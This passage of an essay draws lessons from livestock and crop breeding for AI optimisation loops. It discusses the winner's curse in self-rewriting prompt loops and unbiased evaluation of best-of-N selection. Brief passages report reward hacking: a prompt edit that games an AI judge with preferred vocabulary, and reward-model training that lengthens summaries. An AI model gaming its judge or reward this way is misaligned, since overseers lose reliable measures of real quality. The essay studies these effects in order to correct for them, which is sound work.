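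Breeders responded by changing the index. According to Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*, the national index focused on production until 1994, when it gained measures of udder health and of how long a cow stays productive. Fertile cows tend to stay in the herd longer, so the second measure indirectly favoured fertility. A direct measure of fertility followed in 2003, and VanRaden, Seykora and colleagues (2003) gave it 7% of the total emphasis in *Changes to Evaluation System*. The new index correlated at 0.98 with the old one among recently tested bulls, so their ranking barely changed.

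Observed fertility stopped falling around 2000, which is too early for the direct measure to have been the cause. The 1994 change probably helped, and so did better management. Between 2010 and 2020, the average number of inseminations per conception fell from 2.5 to 2.0.

It is also hard to tell how much of the recovery is genetic, because the heritability of the fertility measure is only 2.9%. For years, the official evaluations showed a declining genetic trend, but the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026) announced a revised model that shows a rising one. The old model had attributed some effects of changing farm practices to the cows' genes.

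A trait may not improve even if it has a positive weight in the index. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2025) forecast the effects of ten years of selection on its current index. Pregnancy rate would fall by 0.2 percentage points, even though fertility has 2.1% of the emphasis, while milk fat would rise by 137 pounds. Pregnancies would shorten by about a day and a half, although their length has no weight in the index. The forecast predates the revised fertility model. A restricted index can hold a trait steady, but only if the breeder measures it.

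Undoing the damage takes a long time. Morton (2023), in *Temporal trends in estimated breeding values for daughter fertility*, tracked the average genetic score for fertility in Australian Holstein herds. It fell from 111 in 1980 to 102 in 2013, then recovered to only 105 by 2022. The scores of newly born bulls had been rising quickly since 2010, but herds still contained many daughters of earlier bulls. Morton estimates that the decline lowered the share of cows pregnant by the sixth week of breeding by 13 to 16 percentage points. He recommends monitoring traits that may matter later, even if breeders aren't selecting on them now.

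A developer who keeps old versions of a model or prompt can reverse a bad change much faster than a breeder can, but only if someone notices the problem. The scores that led to the change may not show it. Wahi describes a prompt edit that raised a judge's acceptance rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edited prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, training on reward-model scores had similar side effects, such as longer summaries.

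### Selecting hens by the group

Some side effects fall on other animals. A hen in a shared cage may lay well partly because she pecks her cage mates or takes their food, and her own egg count doesn't show the harm. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* distinguishes an animal's direct effect on its own performance from its associative effect on others.

William Muir and colleagues selected whole groups of hens, which accounted for both a hen's own performance and her effect on her cagemates. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes how they housed each family together in nine-bird cages and kept or rejected the family based on the group's performance. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens living alone.

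That comparison doesn't show what would have happened if Muir had selected individual hens in the same cages. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarizes a later experiment with Japanese quail that made a closer comparison. The breeders wanted heavier birds and restricted access to food, so the birds had to compete. They selected one line only on each bird's direct effect on its own weight. After 23 cycles, weight had not responded, and mortality had increased. In the other line, they used an index that also counted effects on other birds, and weight rose.

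Developers face the same choice when they select AI agents that will work together. A score for the whole team reflects the extra work an agent creates for others, which the agent's individual score can leave out.

### An index and cut-offs over 20 cycles

By Cochran's theorem, no set of minimum standards can beat the best index in a single round of selection if both use the same information. The theorem doesn't cover several rounds, because the two methods change the variation available to the next round differently.

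Batista and colleagues simulated this for a crop with two traits, estimated with equal accuracy, that had a genetic correlation of −0.5. In each of 20 cycles, the breeder chose 50 parents from 5,000 plants, either by ranking them on an index or by applying a cut-off to the first trait and then to the second. The team ran each programme 50 times and tested accuracies from 0.3 to 0.99.

When a computer chose the best cut-offs in every cycle, selection by cut-offs gained as much as the index at accuracies of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The index did better only at an accuracy of 0.99, where its gain was 4% higher. One might expect a larger lead from Young's one-round figures for two equally important traits that conflict, though Young did not consider selection as strict as one plant in a hundred.

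Fixed cut-offs did much worse. In the next table, the breeder keeps the best 10% of plants on the first trait, then the best 10% of those on the second. The middle column shows how much more gain the index achieved for the same loss of genetic diversity.

| Importance of trait 2 relative to trait 1 | Index's lead over fixed cut-offs | Best share to keep on trait 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29% |
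| 2.5 | 128% | 93% |
| 5 | 310% | 99% |

Even when the two traits were equally important, the best cut-offs kept 29% of plants on the first trait and then only about 3% of those plants on the second. A breeder who uses equal cut-offs because the traits matter equally therefore loses some gain in every cycle.

The index had a side effect of its own. It made the conflict between the traits worse than the optimized cut-offs did:

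| Accuracy | Genetic correlation worsened by: index | Genetic correlation worsened by: cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 64% | 29% |

With the changes in the bottom row, a correlation that starts at −0.50 would move to about −0.82 with the index and −0.65 with cut-offs. The index keeps more plants with one outstanding trait and one ordinary one. After 20 cycles at an accuracy of 0.99, the standard deviation of each trait among the parents had fallen by only 3% to 4% with the index, compared with 55% to 68% with cut-offs. The standard deviation of the total fell by about 60% with both methods. Plants in the index population still differed widely in each trait, but their strengths and weaknesses cancelled out in the total.

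Batista and colleagues say that the more uniform plants produced by cut-offs could suit mechanical harvesting, but they doubt the difference has much practical value. Uniformity may matter more for AI answers. The same conflict can arise without genes, so repeated training on an index of helpfulness and safety could leave a model with some very helpful but risky answers and some very safe but unhelpful ones. A user who gets only one answer might prefer a more consistent model with the same average total.

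The simulation assumed that breeders knew the traits' covariances and that 10,000 genes affected each trait. It also reshuffled genes, which kept supplying new combinations. The near-tie between the index and the best cut-offs may not hold for a training loop without such a source of variety.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the breeder's equation on loops in which a language model edits its own instructions. In each generation, the model receives its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The system scores these on a small set of test items and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. The tasks were classifying questions by type (TREC), classifying bank customers' requests (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang measured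 true accuracy on a further 600 items that the loop never used.

The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the setting.

In nine settings with 8 to 256 test items, Hu and Tang used the reliability of the measurement to predict how much of the winner's measured lead over the other rewrites was real. When they assumed that the rewrites' effects were normally distributed, the predicted ratio of true to measured lead differed from the observed ratio by 0.064 on average. Using the actual distribution cut the difference to 0.034. With 16 items, the winner's true lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

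They also predicted how much the loop would overstate the benefit of an accepted edit. This is harder, because accepting only edits that seem to help adds to the winner's curse. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The loop will accept it about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain will be too high by 7.6 points on average. The edit appears to help by 2.6 points when it actually does harm. For 72 edits accepted in the first generation, the average overstatement in percentage points was:

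| Test items | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The predictions fit well on average but could be off by several points in individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, the overstatement was 12.9 points, while the prediction was 7.0.

The theory doesn't cover the reuse of the same test items in later generations. Hu and Tang measured the effect of this reuse over whole runs, with hypotheses they had written down in advance. The final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the loop's own items than on held-out ones when the loop used 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

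More test items also improved the result on TREC, where the smaller of two models gained 24.2 points with 256 items and 13.7 with 16. On GSM8K, no version gained more than 3.1 points, and the number of items made no clear difference.

An obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting an edit. For a single decision with fresh test items and independent errors, the best rule accepts an edit only if its measured gain exceeds

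**threshold = −μ × e² / s²**

where μ is the average true effect of an edit, s is the standard deviation of those effects, and e is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If the average edit does harm, μ is negative and the threshold is above zero. With μ at −5 points, s at 5 and e at 10, an edit would need a measured gain of 20 points.

None of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tested beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, a rule based on this reasoning ended 2.1 points lower on average, with an uncertainty range from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 higher. Choosing an edit on half the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower, which could be chance. A conventional significance test lost 7.4 points on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. With 16 items, an edit passes that test only if it corrects at least five wrong answers and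 spoils no right ones, so the test blocks many useful edits along with the harmful ones.

Reusing the test items may also make greedy acceptance stricter than it looks. An instruction accepted partly by luck keeps its inflated score, which later edits have to beat. Hu and Tang found that scores overstated the benefit of edits accepted later in a run by less than the fresh-item theory predicts, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

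They then examined two existing programs for improving prompts. MIPROv2 searches a largely fixed set of candidate instructions. Using 256 items instead of 16 raised its true gain on TREC from 5.8 points to 11.4, as the breeder's equation would predict when accuracy rises and the number of candidates stays the same. GEPA keeps writing new candidates within a fixed budget, so it could try 91 candidate programs with 16 items but only nine with 256. Its true gain on TREC was about the same either way, 18.5 and 19.0 points, because the larger search made up for the noisier scores. With 16 items, however, GEPA's own scores overstated the gain by 26.5 points.

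All these experiments changed instructions, and the largest model that wrote the instructions had 27 billion parameters. A loop that retrains a model's weights could behave differently, but it shares the basic problem of reusing a small set of noisy scores to decide what to keep.

### The price of an unbiased evaluation

A developer can correct the reported progress without changing how the loop selects. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 items that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop used with 16 items, and removed the average bias. The typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain, so detecting an improvement of a few points would take several hundred fresh items.

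Sometimes a developer has only the scores used to choose the winner. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) study what the developer can still learn from those scores when a noisy judge has scored every answer several times. With three scores per answer, for example, the developer can choose a winner on the first two and evaluate it on the third. Holding out each score in turn and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate if the judge's errors are independent.

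However, the estimate describes selection on two scores, and the system may select on all three. Shah and Li prove that if each answer has K scores, an unbiased estimate exists for selection on fewer than K scores, but none exists for selection on all K without further assumptions.

Removing the bias also makes the estimate noisier. If two answers are equally good and each has 16 scores, the held-out estimate has 1.9 times the expected squared error of the winner's average score, even though that average is biased upwards. With 100 scores per answer, the ratio is 3.2. A developer who wants the smallest error on a single prompt may therefore prefer the biased estimate. A developer averaging over many prompts has more reason to use the unbiased one, because averaging reduces noise but not bias.

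If the judge is still available, a much simpler solution is to select the winner using all the existing scores, then have the judge score it again and use only the new score for the evaluation. For best-of-16 with one score per answer, this takes a seventeenth judge call.

Scoring an answer again removes the effect of luck only if the new score's error is independent of the first. In one of Shah and Li's simulations, the errors in repeated scores of the same answer had a correlation of 0.4, which left the held-out estimate too high by 0.135, about a third of the standard deviation of a single score's error. Their tests used only artificial scores, and a real judge may repeat its mistakes more consistently. In Wahi's example, the same judge would probably have accepted the reworded explanations just as readily a second time.
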